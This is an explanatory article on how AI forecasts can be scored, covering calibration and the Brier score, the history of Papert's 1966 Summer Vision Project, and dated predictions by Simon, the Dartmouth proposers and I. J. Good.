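# The track record of AI forecasts since the 1966 Summer Vision Project

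## What an AI forecast is and how it can be scored

People who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) have been predicting its progress, often with dates attached, since the 1950s. In 1966 Seymour Papert of MIT planned to have summer workers build a large part of a visual system in one season. In the 2020s heads of AI companies name the year in which they expect machines to match people at most work. Many early predictions dated general machine intelligence far too early, while many from the 2020s dated particular achievements too late. Comparing these predictions requires a common way to state and score them, but most public talk about the future of AI is not in a form that anyone could score. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that debates about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts". To address this, they put precisely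 worded questions to a panel of 339 experts every month.

### The parts of a forecast

A timeline forecast states when AI will reach a given ability, or how likely AI is to reach it by a given date. It should preferably include both a date and a probability, and it needs resolution criteria, meaning a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true. Forecasters can give a date for a set probability or a probability for a set date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked half of its respondents, all AI researchers, for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone. It asked the other half for the chance of the milestone within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

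Old forecasts often lack one or more of these parts. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, from the foundation Open Philanthropy, explains with examples why the foundation learned little when it looked for long-range predictions whose accuracy it could check. One forecast from 1964 had automation advancing by 2000 "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear how many services count as "many", or whether a machine has a high IQ if it passes IQ tests and can do nothing else, or if it plays chess better than people. If chess is enough, the forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, but if general intellect is required, it failed. The forecasters also gave no probability, so nobody can tell whether they were confident or guessing. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million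 by 2000 is specific enough to check against the measured figure, which was about 370.

One precise question about AI, which the expert panel answered in 2025, is how probable it is that AI will solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. These are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000, and only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved when the panel answered. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains how the question is resolved. The Clay Institute must declare the problem solved, which it does only after the solution has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. AI has "substantially assisted" if five specialists would agree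 that its contribution was original, important and probably not achievable without AI.

The forecaster in that interview, Dan Mayland, is a superforecaster, a person with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on politics and economics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators first used the name for the most accurate two percent of entrants in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Mayland noticed that, because of the two-year wait, a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by 2027. He therefore gave a 2% chance for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

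AI then solved such problems sooner than most of these forecasts implied. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow (*Navier-Stokes and Lean*, Computational Complexity, 2026). On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed the steps within a day. The panel's question for 2027 will still resolve "no", because a two-year wait from September 2026 ends in September 2028, so Mayland's forecast of 2% will score almost perfectly. The outcome for 2030 is also uncertain, since the Clay Institute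 announced that the Poincaré proof met the conditions seven years after it was published.

Whether the same proofs count depends on the rules used to score a forecast. The forecasting site Metaculus asks when an AI system "operating independently" will solve a Millennium problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. A proof that a mathematician found together with Claude may not qualify. The median date from seventeen forecasters in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035. Grace and colleagues used a much looser test in their survey. They asked researchers when a task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. For long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem, the researchers' combined answer gave a 50% chance within 27 years, or by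 around 2050. By that test, AI reached the milestone about 24 years before that date.

### What the forecast is about

The ability is usually the hardest part of a forecast to define. The main surveys of researchers cover high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues define as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Müller and Bostrom coined the term in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) for a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They later conceded that they could have specified whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most people work in. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) extended the definition to all tasks and added the condition on cost. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses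 the term for AI that beats people at every cognitive task, which excludes physical work such as plumbing. Participants in that project's 2025 round gave a median date of 2030, against 2047 in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. Part of that gap comes from differences in who was asked and when, but part comes only from the different definitions of HLMI.

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems used to score AI systems, so a forecaster can predict a score by a given date and anyone can later look up the result. The score may still be a poor measure of the ability people care about. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. After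 that, the leading models' scores were so close that the test barely distinguished between them. Some systems also do well on a benchmark because its questions have leaked into their training data.

Forecasters also need to separate capability, what a system can do in tests, from deployment, how widely people use it in ordinary work. Sarma and colleagues point out that an AI researcher who expects human-level systems by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. By the end of 2024, for example, driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers but supplied only an estimated 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips. In his interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, Mayland compares capability to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, one city and one regulator at a time. His median forecast for 2027 was 2.2% of trips, compared with 7.3%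 for the panel's experts.

### Direction and confidence

A forecast is too early if its date passes before the event happens, and too late if the event happens before its date. The same terms describe which way a forecaster leaned when giving a probability instead of a date. For example, someone who in 2023 gave an achievement a 3% chance of happening by the end of 2026 leaned too late if it happened by then.

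That person may also have been overconfident, which is a separate fault. Overconfidence means giving probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, or narrower ranges, than one's knowledge justifies. Forecasts can be overconfident in either direction, such as 97% for a machine that never arrives or 3% for one that does. Underconfidence means giving probabilities too near the middle, or ranges too wide. If someone gives 40% to each of ten milestones and nine of them arrive on time, the forecasts lean late but are underconfident rather than overconfident.

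A 3% forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens, because events that deserve 3% happen about three times in a hundred. In the survey answer on mathematics, the researchers' median date of 2050 was too late, but they had not ruled out 2026, since even odds by 2050 include the chance of an earlier date. Whether they were overconfident depends on how much probability they placed on the first three years, which we can't tell from the median alone.

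### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Meteorologists checked the calibration of weather forecasts long before anyone did the same for AI forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, grouped 85 forecasts of rain by the probability given and counted how often it rained. It rained 7% of the time when the forecasters had said less than 20%, which is about right, but only half the time when they had said 80% or more.

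Brier's paper also introduced the score that now bears his name. In its usual modern form it is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

score = (probability − outcome)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores. Suppose three people forecast an event at 5%, 25% and 50%, and it happens. The first scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, the second 0.5625 and the third 0.25. If it does not happen, the 5% forecast scores best and the 50% forecast worst.

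| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average score if the true chance is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.2275 |
| 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

The last column shows why forecasters trust this rule. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the average score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Forecasters therefore do best on average by giving their honest estimate, and exaggerating worsens their score in the long run. Brier warned that a forecaster would be "fooling nobody but himself" by stating only zeros and ones without the skill to back them.

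A score means little without something to compare it with. Brier's example of ten rain forecasts averages 0.095 on the modern scale, where lower is better (he added the errors for rain and for no rain, so his own figure is double that, 0.19). It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell them apart would have done best by saying 30% every time, for a score of 0.21, more than twice that of the actual forecasts. Most old predictions about technology have no such baseline. Open Philanthropy notes that one can look impressively calibrated by forecasting coin flips at 50%, and that people who stick to easy subjects will have better Brier scores than people who take on hard ones.

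### Why one event settles so little

In the example above, the person who said 50% scored better on that event than the person who said 5%, but this doesn't show that the 5% was badly calibrated. A perfectly calibrated person who says 5% on a hundred separate occasions will still score 0.9025 about five times. Testing calibration requires checking whether, over the whole run of forecasts, events given a 5% chance happened about 5% of the time.

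Judging forecasts of rare events takes a very long run of them. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening in any year, or one every 50 years on average. Until it happens, a forecaster who says 0% every year scores better than one who correctly says 2%, by 0.0004 a year. If it happens in the fiftieth year, their total scores are 1.00 and 0.98 (lower is better), a difference too small to show much about who was right. Forecasts about AI are also weaker evidence because they tend to be wrong together. If one unforeseen advance raises scores on ten benchmarks in the same year, ten wrong forecasts are closer to one mistake than to ten.

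### Forecasts that have not come due

A forecast cannot count as right before its date has come, however sensible it looks or however many experts share it. For example, the 2047 median for HLMI will prove too late if HLMI arrives before then, but it cannot prove too early until 2047 has passed.

This lopsidedness distorts any early count of errors. Among forecasts whose dates are still to come, only those that were too late can already be marked wrong, such as the 2050 date for mathematics. A tally of the mistakes in a recent survey would therefore include too many of that kind today, because forecasts that are too early can't be marked wrong until their dates pass. Probability questions have the same bias, because they can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. A fair count includes all the forecasts for a date that has passed, whether right or wrong.

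A forecaster's short-range record is available sooner than the results of their long-range forecasts, but it may be a poor guide to them. Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's large forecasting study, looked one to six months ahead, according to Open Philanthropy. Sempere suspects that habits that help over months, especially assuming that things will change more slowly than one thinks, may do harm over decades. But Sempere also cites a 2023 study in which experts forecasting slow-changing features of world politics 25 years ahead achieved a Brier score of 0.07. That looks like a good score, but "no change" is usually a safe forecast for such features, so without a baseline it is hard to know how much skill the score reflects.

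## The Summer Vision Project of 1966

In the summer of 1966, Seymour Papert drew up a plan at MIT that writers often cite as an example of early optimism about AI. *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) proposed using the MIT group's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". It set target months for only a few steps of the work, and even those took far longer than planned. The plan was more modest than the popular version of the story, in which somebody at MIT expected one or a few students to solve computer vision before the autumn.

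### The memo of July 7

Papert wrote the memo for the Artificial Intelligence Group of Project MAC, a large MIT computing project funded by ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. He chose vision partly because it divides into sub-problems that people could work on independently while still contributing to one system. He hoped this system would be complex enough to be a landmark in pattern recognition. He fixed the structure of the work only until some point in July and invited everyone to help plan the rest.

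The pictures were to come from a vidisector, a camera that let a computer measure the light at chosen points of a scene. Papert set three general goals. The programs should separate figure from ground by dividing a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos". They should describe each region's shape and surface, which he considered inseparable in practice from finding the regions. Finally, they should name the objects by matching them against a vocabulary of known ones. He gave no date for any of these general goals.

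The dates applied to a series of increasingly difficult test scenes. In July the system was to analyze scenes of balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap. Each face would have a uniform color or texture, and the background would be plain. In August the first priority was to handle the same kinds of objects with more complicated surfaces and backgrounds, such as a cigarette pack with writing and colored bands, or a cylindrical battery. After that, Papert wanted to add objects such as tools and cups.

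He split the programming into ten parts and named eleven people to do it.

| Part | Job | People |
|---|---|---|
| Quality functions | Measure brightness, color and texture | Speciner, with Gosper |
| Quality distribution analysis | Choose the measurements that suit the scene | Simpson |
| Preliminary region proposal | Find connected areas with constant surface properties | Sussman |
| Symbolic picture model | Keep track of the areas searched and the regions found | Lamport |
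| Property lists | Record each region's size, boundary, neighbors and so on | Sussman, Lamport |
| Principal boundary | Trace each region's outer edge in fine detail | Sussman, consulting Greenblatt and Gosper |
| Curve properties | Test whether a curve is straight, convex, smooth and so on | White, Geffner, Simpson |
| Curve segmentation | Divide each edge into simple pieces | White, Geffner, Simpson |
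| Global surface properties | Detect shading, highlights and changes in texture | Benjamin, Speciner |
| Object identification and executive | Match descriptions to known objects and direct the other parts | Henneman, Guzman, Sussman |

Papert meant the parts to work together as follows when the camera looks down slightly on a plain cylinder standing on a table. The camera measures the light at each point through color filters, and the program computes other quantities from these readings, such as the ratio of one color to another. It then picks the quantities that suit the scene. The region finder looks for connected patches where those quantities stay constant, and Lamport's program calls it repeatedly until the picture model is complete. The region finder should find two patches for the cylinder, the top and the curved side.

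Next, the program examines the rectangle around each patch in finer detail and lists the points along the patch's outer edge in order. The curve programs turn that list into a description. For a cylinder, the top has a single smooth, convex edge, and the edge of the side has four pieces: a line, a smooth convex curve, another line and a smooth concave curve, with opposite pieces parallel. The identification program has a set of rules, each pairing a pattern with an action, and one of its patterns is this description. If the patches match it, the program identifies them as a cylinder.

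The memo lacks most of the information needed to score it as a forecast. Papert gave no probabilities and did not say how many scenes the programs had to analyze or how often they could fail. The July and August steps are also targets for a team, which may differ from what Papert privately expected, and a graded list allows for stopping partway.

### The story about Minsky and Sussman

In the best-known version of these events, Marvin Minsky asked an undergraduate named Gerald Sussman to connect a camera to a computer over the summer of 1966 and get the computer to describe what it saw. Papert, who ran the group with Minsky, doesn't appear in this version, which Margaret Boden tells in *Mind as Machine* (2006), a history of cognitive science. Boden took the story from Crevier's *AI* (1993), a history of the field published 27 years after that summer.

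Some of the story fits the memo. Sussman coordinated the project's meetings, and Papert assigned him to four of its ten parts, more than anyone else. But ten other people also had parts, and Papert does not mention Minsky. The goal was a system that could handle a growing set of simple objects, not one that could describe whatever it saw. The workers were not all students there just for the summer, since *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) lists eight of the eleven as members of the group. Minsky may still have said something similar to Sussman before Papert wrote the memo, but the memo is no evidence that he did.

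Other writers name Papert but overstate the project's goal. Stanford Engineering's *Stanford team creates computer vision algorithm can describe photos* describes a summer project "to create computer vision" and calls its timeline "exceedingly optimistic". Papert gave no timeline for vision as a whole, but "exceedingly optimistic" is a fair description of his timeline for the July and August scenes.

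Minsky put dates on general machine intelligence on other occasions, but he was guarded when he discussed the vision work in MIT Technology Review's *The Tricky Challenge of Making Machines That See* (1968). He said that the group did not like to predict how far AI could go with the ideas it had, and that a problem could seem insurmountable until someone found a simple new idea that solved it.

### What the group built

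Leslie Lamport, later famous for his work on distributed computing, was one of the summer workers. He wrote *Summer Vision Programs* (Lamport, 1966) that October. Its 25 pages of documentation start from a square array of numbers that describes a scene. In a later note on the document, Lamport recalls programming for a vision project that summer in Lisp, a language popular in AI research. He does not remember the document, which appears to describe his programs, and considers it of no technical interest. The summer therefore produced at least some code, but Lamport's note does not suggest that it was a major advance.

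The group had more success with blocks. *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* (Minsky and Papert, 1973) dates its first programs for building towers by sight to 1965–66. These programs could see real blocks if the light was good and no block hid another. With bricks, therefore, the group was already close to handling the July scenes around the time Papert wrote his memo. By spring 1968, it had combined a computer, a camera and a mechanical arm into a system that recognized blocks of various sizes and shapes. According to MIT Technology Review, the system could stack the blocks into the tallest possible tower, or sort them by size, without step-by-step instructions.

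In their progress report, which covers some work up to February 1970, Minsky and Papert describe a complete chain of programs from picture to named object. Thomas Binford's program extracted lines from the picture, and Hosakere Mahabala's worked out how the lines joined. Adolfo Guzman, whom Papert had assigned to object identification in 1966, wrote a program that grouped the resulting regions into solid bodies. Patrick Winston's program then recognized the bodies as wedges, pyramids or rectangular blocks. It could also learn structures from examples. Given an arch and then a similar structure with touching supports, labeled as not an arch, it added a rule that an arch's supports must not touch.

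The early stages were still difficult. Binford had tried much the same method as in the 1966 plan, finding patches of even appearance and tracing their boundaries, but the boundaries were hard to turn into useful descriptions. Members of the group had written at least five programs for describing a row of boundary points as a curve. Minsky and Papert thought nobody understood any of these programs well enough to call it theoretically firm.

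Minsky and Papert told their funder in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (December 1970) that existing systems worked well only in "artificially and geometrically clean" scenes, with very simple objects and few shadows or reflections. They wanted a system that could analyze a desk littered with books, pens and telephones, and conceded that they did not have one. By their proposal of June 1973, the MIT system could still deal only with objects that had flat, uniform faces. It could not handle balls and cylinders, which Papert had planned for July 1966. Berthold Horn had written a separate experimental program that recovered the shape of a sphere from its shading, but it assumed an evenly colored surface and a compact source of light.

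### When machines reached each goal

So machines could recognize the bricks by about 1966 to 1968, depending on how strict the test is. Curved objects took longer. In the 1970s Binford and others began to describe them as "generalized cylinders", solids made by sweeping a cross-section along an axis. Ramakant Nevatia and Binford used these descriptions to recognize curved objects in 1977, but they measured depth with a laser instead of working from an ordinary picture.

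Papert treated writing and colored bands, like those on a cigarette pack, as a complication to add once the program could handle plain objects. He did not anticipate that these markings would make the pack easy to recognize. From the late 1990s, David Lowe and other researchers recognized particular objects by matching small, distinctive patches between pictures, and a printed pack has plenty of those. In *Computer vision*, a lecture on the history of the field, Lazebnik (2023) credits such local features with having "solved" the recognition of particular objects.

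Recognizing tools and cups is a different problem, because a program must identify cups it has never seen before. Lazebnik lists early models of object categories from the late 1990s and says recognizing general categories became a central problem in the 2000s and 2010s. The decisive result came in 2012 from the ImageNet contest, where programs labeled photographs using 1,000 categories, including cups, hammers and screwdrivers. An answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network that had learned from about 1.2 million labeled photographs, and its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. By 2015 the winning error rate was below 4%, compared with about 5% for a trained person who had taken the same test. If the 2012 result counts as meeting the last of the August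 extensions, it came 46 years late.

Specialists did not see the advance coming either. *Foundations of Computer Vision*, a textbook begun less than two years before 2012, recalls that the field was then "moving ahead steadily", unaware of the revolution about to happen. Although Papert's plan had been too early, a forecast for object recognition that extrapolated this steady progress would have been too late.

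Programs could name objects before they could separate every object from its background, which was the memo's first goal. Szeliski (2022) wrote in the standard textbook *Computer Vision* that programs could outline most of the people and objects in a photograph "with moderate success", and illustrated this with a method from 2017. Papert planned for the programs to find regions first and name objects last, but the 2012 network learned to name the main object in a photograph without outlining it first.

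In 2026, phones can name a cup or a hammer in an ordinary photograph, and the task is no longer a research problem. General-purpose AI models can list the objects on a cluttered desk like the one Minsky and Papert had in mind in 1970, read the print on a packet and answer questions about the scene. Szeliski also wrote that having a computer explain an image as well as a two-year-old remained an elusive dream. For ordinary photographs, that is largely no longer true, because of models that work with both images and text.

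### Why the task was harder than it looked

Szeliski calls vision an inverse problem. Physics determines what picture a scene will produce, but the picture does not contain enough information to determine the scene. A dark line could be an edge, a shadow, a crack or a painted stripe, and a program has to use other knowledge about light and objects to choose between them.

Even blocks raise this problem. Minsky and Papert's progress report describes how Arnold Griffith measured the light along lines across a picture of three dull white cubes under one lamp. The brightness changed at the outer edges of the cubes, but also at a highlight on a front edge, a reflection of one cube in another, the crack between two cubes, a spot of dirt and the borders of shadows. A program that looks for patches of constant brightness may therefore cut one face in two at a reflection, or miss a faint edge and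 merge two faces.

Minsky and Papert concluded that most earlier attempts had failed because they processed the picture in separate stages, with each stage passing its mistakes to the next. If each stage is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, five stages are all right 59% of the time, and ten stages only 35%. They proposed letting later stages correct earlier ones. For example, a program that has identified a box can estimate where a missing edge should be and check that part of the picture again. Papert's 1966 plan already included a little of this, since its rules for identifying objects could call any other function of the system.

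People easily overlook such difficulties because they see without effort. According to Szeliski, early AI researchers believed that logic and planning were intrinsically harder than perception. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who also forecast machine intelligence from trends in computing power, described the opposite pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. His explanation was that perception and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is so recent that people are not very good at it and therefore find it hard.

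Minsky and Papert (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, describe a 1964 program from their own laboratory, written by Thomas Evans, that did about as well as fifteen-year-olds on geometric puzzles from intelligence tests. These puzzles ask which figure is to C as B is to A. The program did the part of the task that people think of as clever, but Evans had to type in a description of each figure because the vision programs of the time were too unreliable.

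Minsky and Papert also explained why nobody could have planned the work by introspection. People entering a room feel that they see all of it, although most of it is out of focus at any moment, and they can say very little about how they see. Minsky and Papert thought that people are bad at describing their mental processes in general. Someone who can't observe the steps of a task will probably underestimate how many there are.

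Moravec's paradox explains only part of the delay. Papert ruled out overlapping objects and patterned surfaces for July, so he clearly did not think everyday vision was easy. Researchers also lacked the method that eventually worked. In Lazebnik's view, the field undervalued data and learning for decades, but Papert's team could hardly have used the 2012 method even if someone had suggested it. One color photograph at the size Krizhevsky and colleagues used takes up about 1.6 million bits, while the entire memory of the computer on which Evans ran his program held about 1.2 million.

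Another cause is the planning fallacy, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named in 1979. People tend to estimate how long a project will take by imagining its steps going to plan, and neglect how long similar projects took. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested this in a 1994 study of 37 students who were finishing a thesis. On average, the students expected to need 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it could, but they took 56.

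Papert's schedule also looks optimistic. He allowed three and a half weeks for the July scenes, although the work had ten parts that depended on one another. The closest precedent was Lawrence Roberts's 1963 doctoral thesis at MIT, in which a program recovered solid shapes from photographs of flat-faced objects. Roberts had simplified the problem by giving the program models of the objects in advance. Since even that had been a doctoral project for one researcher, Papert should have expected a system that also handled balls and cylinders to take more than a month. Still, he may have set the targets high to give his summer workers something to aim at.

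The 1973 proposal is better evidence because Minsky and Papert stated their expectations in it. They listed milestones and said that they "would be surprised if any of them took as much as three years". In one, a person would tell a computer in everyday English that a circuit board probably had a faulty diode. The computer, equipped with a camera and a mechanical hand, would check the diode and replace it without a diagram of the board. Other milestones were to make a cup of instant coffee and to describe in words what a cartoon shows. Minsky and Papert guessed that intelligence had fewer subsystems than an Apollo mission, and that the laboratory had already considered a significant fraction of what was necessary. No machine could do the diode task in 1976. After seven years of learning how hard vision was, they had lengthened their schedule from weeks to years, but it was still decades too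 short.

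## Predictions by AI's founders, 1957 to 1970

Papert's 1966 plan covered only vision. Around the same time, other founders of AI gave dates for much larger achievements, including machines that could do everything people can do. Nearly all of these dates were too early, usually by decades. But the original wording is often more cautious than the versions in circulation, and a journalist may have invented the most extreme prediction.

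### One summer at Dartmouth

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the field its name and requested funds to bring ten people to Dartmouth College for two months in 1956. John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth, wrote it with Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester, who designed computers at IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, who had founded information theory. The four conjectured that people could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a "significant advance" on at least one of these problems in a summer.

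The summer went differently. McCarthy (1987) recalls in *The Dartmouth Conference* that the Rockefeller Foundation gave half of the $15,000 he had asked for, so late that most people had already made plans. Some of those invited never came, almost all the others came only for short visits, and there was "no real joint work". Two projects had results from working programs, both started before the meeting: a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw that proved theorems in logic, and one by Arthur Samuel that learned to play checkers. McCarthy traced two later results to the summer: a geometry theorem prover that Herbert Gelernter finished at IBM by 1959, and some of the ideas behind the programming language Lisp.

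*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) calls the proposal "wildly inaccurate", but adds that it would have looked like the most reliable estimate of its time. That verdict is a little harsh, because the forecast required an advance on only one of several problems and depended on a group working together for a summer, which never happened. Still, McCarthy said in 2006 that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations, mainly because AI was harder than its founders had thought (cited in Muehlhauser, 2016). Machines that could use ordinary language well arrived in the early 2020s, more than 65 years after the workshop.

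### Four predictions for 1967

Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published an address that Simon had given on November 14, 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long passages from it. Simon predicted that four things would happen within ten years:

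- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

He also said that in "a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, but gave no date. None of the four predictions had come true when the ten years ended in November 1967.

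The chess prediction is the easiest to score. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a player who remembers laughing at it because "I knew too much about chess". In 1967 the best program, written by Richard Greenblatt of the MIT group, had only begun to enter amateur tournaments. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, so Simon was twenty-nine and a half years too early. Deep Blue never held the title, but a match against the champion is a fair test of what Simon meant.

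When the theorem prediction came true depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that people had failed to solve for about sixty years. If that counts, the prediction was 29 years too early. But few mathematicians outside the specialty had been waiting for the answer, and the program only proved the theorem, since a person had come up with the conjecture. A stricter judge might count only the famous problems that AI solved in 2026, which would make the error 59 years.

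As evidence for his prediction about music, Simon cited the ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois that composed in the style of Palestrina. A "competent judge" had told him that the results were aesthetically interesting. He didn't specify which critics had to agree, or how many. In the 1990s David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence wrote pieces in the styles of dead composers, and in 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook one of them for Bach. By that standard the prediction was about 30 years too early. However, Cope's program recombined patterns from a composer's existing works, and some critics would have refused to credit the machine.

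The prediction about psychology has not come true. Gigerenzer and Goldstein explain that Simon regarded a program that simulates thought as a theory in the same sense as a system of equations in physics. The Social Science Research Council describes an early group of researchers who learned to program and agreed that simulation had a future in psychology. But Simon's speech drew heavy criticism from psychologists and from mathematicians such as Richard Bellman. Psychologists did adopt the vocabulary of information processing, and a generous judge might accept some of their theories as qualitative statements about programs. But 59 years after the deadline, most psychological theories are still expressed in ordinary words or as statistical models.

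### How Deep Blue won

Shannon had described the basic method for computer chess in 1950. The program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each one, then its own answers to those, and so on for a set number of turns. A formula scores each final position by counting the pieces and weighing factors such as the king's safety. The program then works backward, using the highest score at its own turns and the lowest at the opponent's, on the assumption that each side will pick its best move. This gives a value for every move it could make now, and it plays the one with the highest value.

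The difficulty is the number of positions. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking twelve turns ahead means considering

35¹² ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁸ positions.

A program can skip most positions. Once it finds one reply that refutes a move, it doesn't need to examine the others. In the best case this leaves about 2 × 35⁶, or 3.7 billion positions. Deep Blue examined around 200 million a second on hundreds of specially designed chips, and would have needed about 18 seconds to examine them all. In real games a program can't skip as many positions, and Deep Blue also followed forcing lines much further than twelve turns. Its engineers worked with grandmasters to tune the scoring formula and prepare a library of openings.

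By contrast, human chess masters seldom examine more than about 100 branches before moving, Simon said in *Artificial Intelligence Current Status and Future Potential*, a talk from the 1980s. They rely on recognizing familiar patterns, and a grandmaster knows at least 50,000 of them. After looking at a position from a real game for ten seconds, a grandmaster can put 23 or more of its 25 pieces back in place, while a good amateur can place six or seven. When the pieces are arranged at random, the grandmaster does no better than the amateur.

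Simon and Newell had hoped to reach the chess championship with programs that searched selectively, somewhat as people do. Deep Blue lacked the knowledge to search that way and made up for it with speed. The 1955 Dartmouth proposal had stated that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity", but in chess, capacity turned out to be a large part of the problem. The task took almost 50 years, which Schaeffer, a computer scientist who works on games, considers "a remarkably short time".

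### "Any work that a man can do"

In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of the future, Simon made his most quoted prediction, that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". That sets the deadline at 1980, although writers who cite a 1965 reprint often give 1985. No machine could do this by either date, and none can at the end of 2026.

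As Muehlhauser points out, Simon qualified this in the next sentence of the essay, where he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in several kinds of job. Comparative advantage means being relatively better at one task than at others, even if someone else is better at all of them. Suppose a machine works ten times as fast as a person at bookkeeping and twice as fast at gardening. An hour of machine time saves ten hours of human bookkeeping but only two of gardening. If there aren't enough machines for everything, their owners will use them for bookkeeping and hire people to garden.

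Simon thought people would have a comparative advantage in handling rough and irregular surroundings (operating earth-moving equipment, for example), in some kinds of problem solving without a set procedure, and in services that depend on meeting people face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was talking about anything like HLMI. He is right about cost, since HLMI has to be cheaper than people at every task, and Simon expected otherwise. But people can have a comparative advantage even if machines can do every job, and Simon opened the famous sentence with the word "technologically". He predicted that machines would be capable of doing every job, and that prediction was wrong.

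His forecast about deployment did much better. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, found that the essay's predictions "hold up remarkably well", unlike Simon's better-known ones about AI research. Since then, language models have taken on some of the problem solving that Simon reserved for people, while people still do most of the work on rough ground. In his talk from the 1980s, Simon said that professors were easier to automate than bulldozer drivers, and admitted that the slow progress on senses and movement had surprised him. Yet he had himself singled out the drivers of such machines as hard to automate in 1960.

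### Good's moving date

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, made at least four predictions of when machine intelligence would arrive. Muehlhauser collected them.

| Published | What Good expected | When | Years past the latest date by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1979, with a range from 1972 to 1989 | 37 |
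| 1962 | Machines that cause an explosion in science | 1978 | 48 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By 2000 | 26 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years | 22 |

The 1959 forecast's range of 13 to 30 years comes from his wording, twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". The estimate assumed that people would manage it within a century at all, by 2059, which he thought more likely than not.

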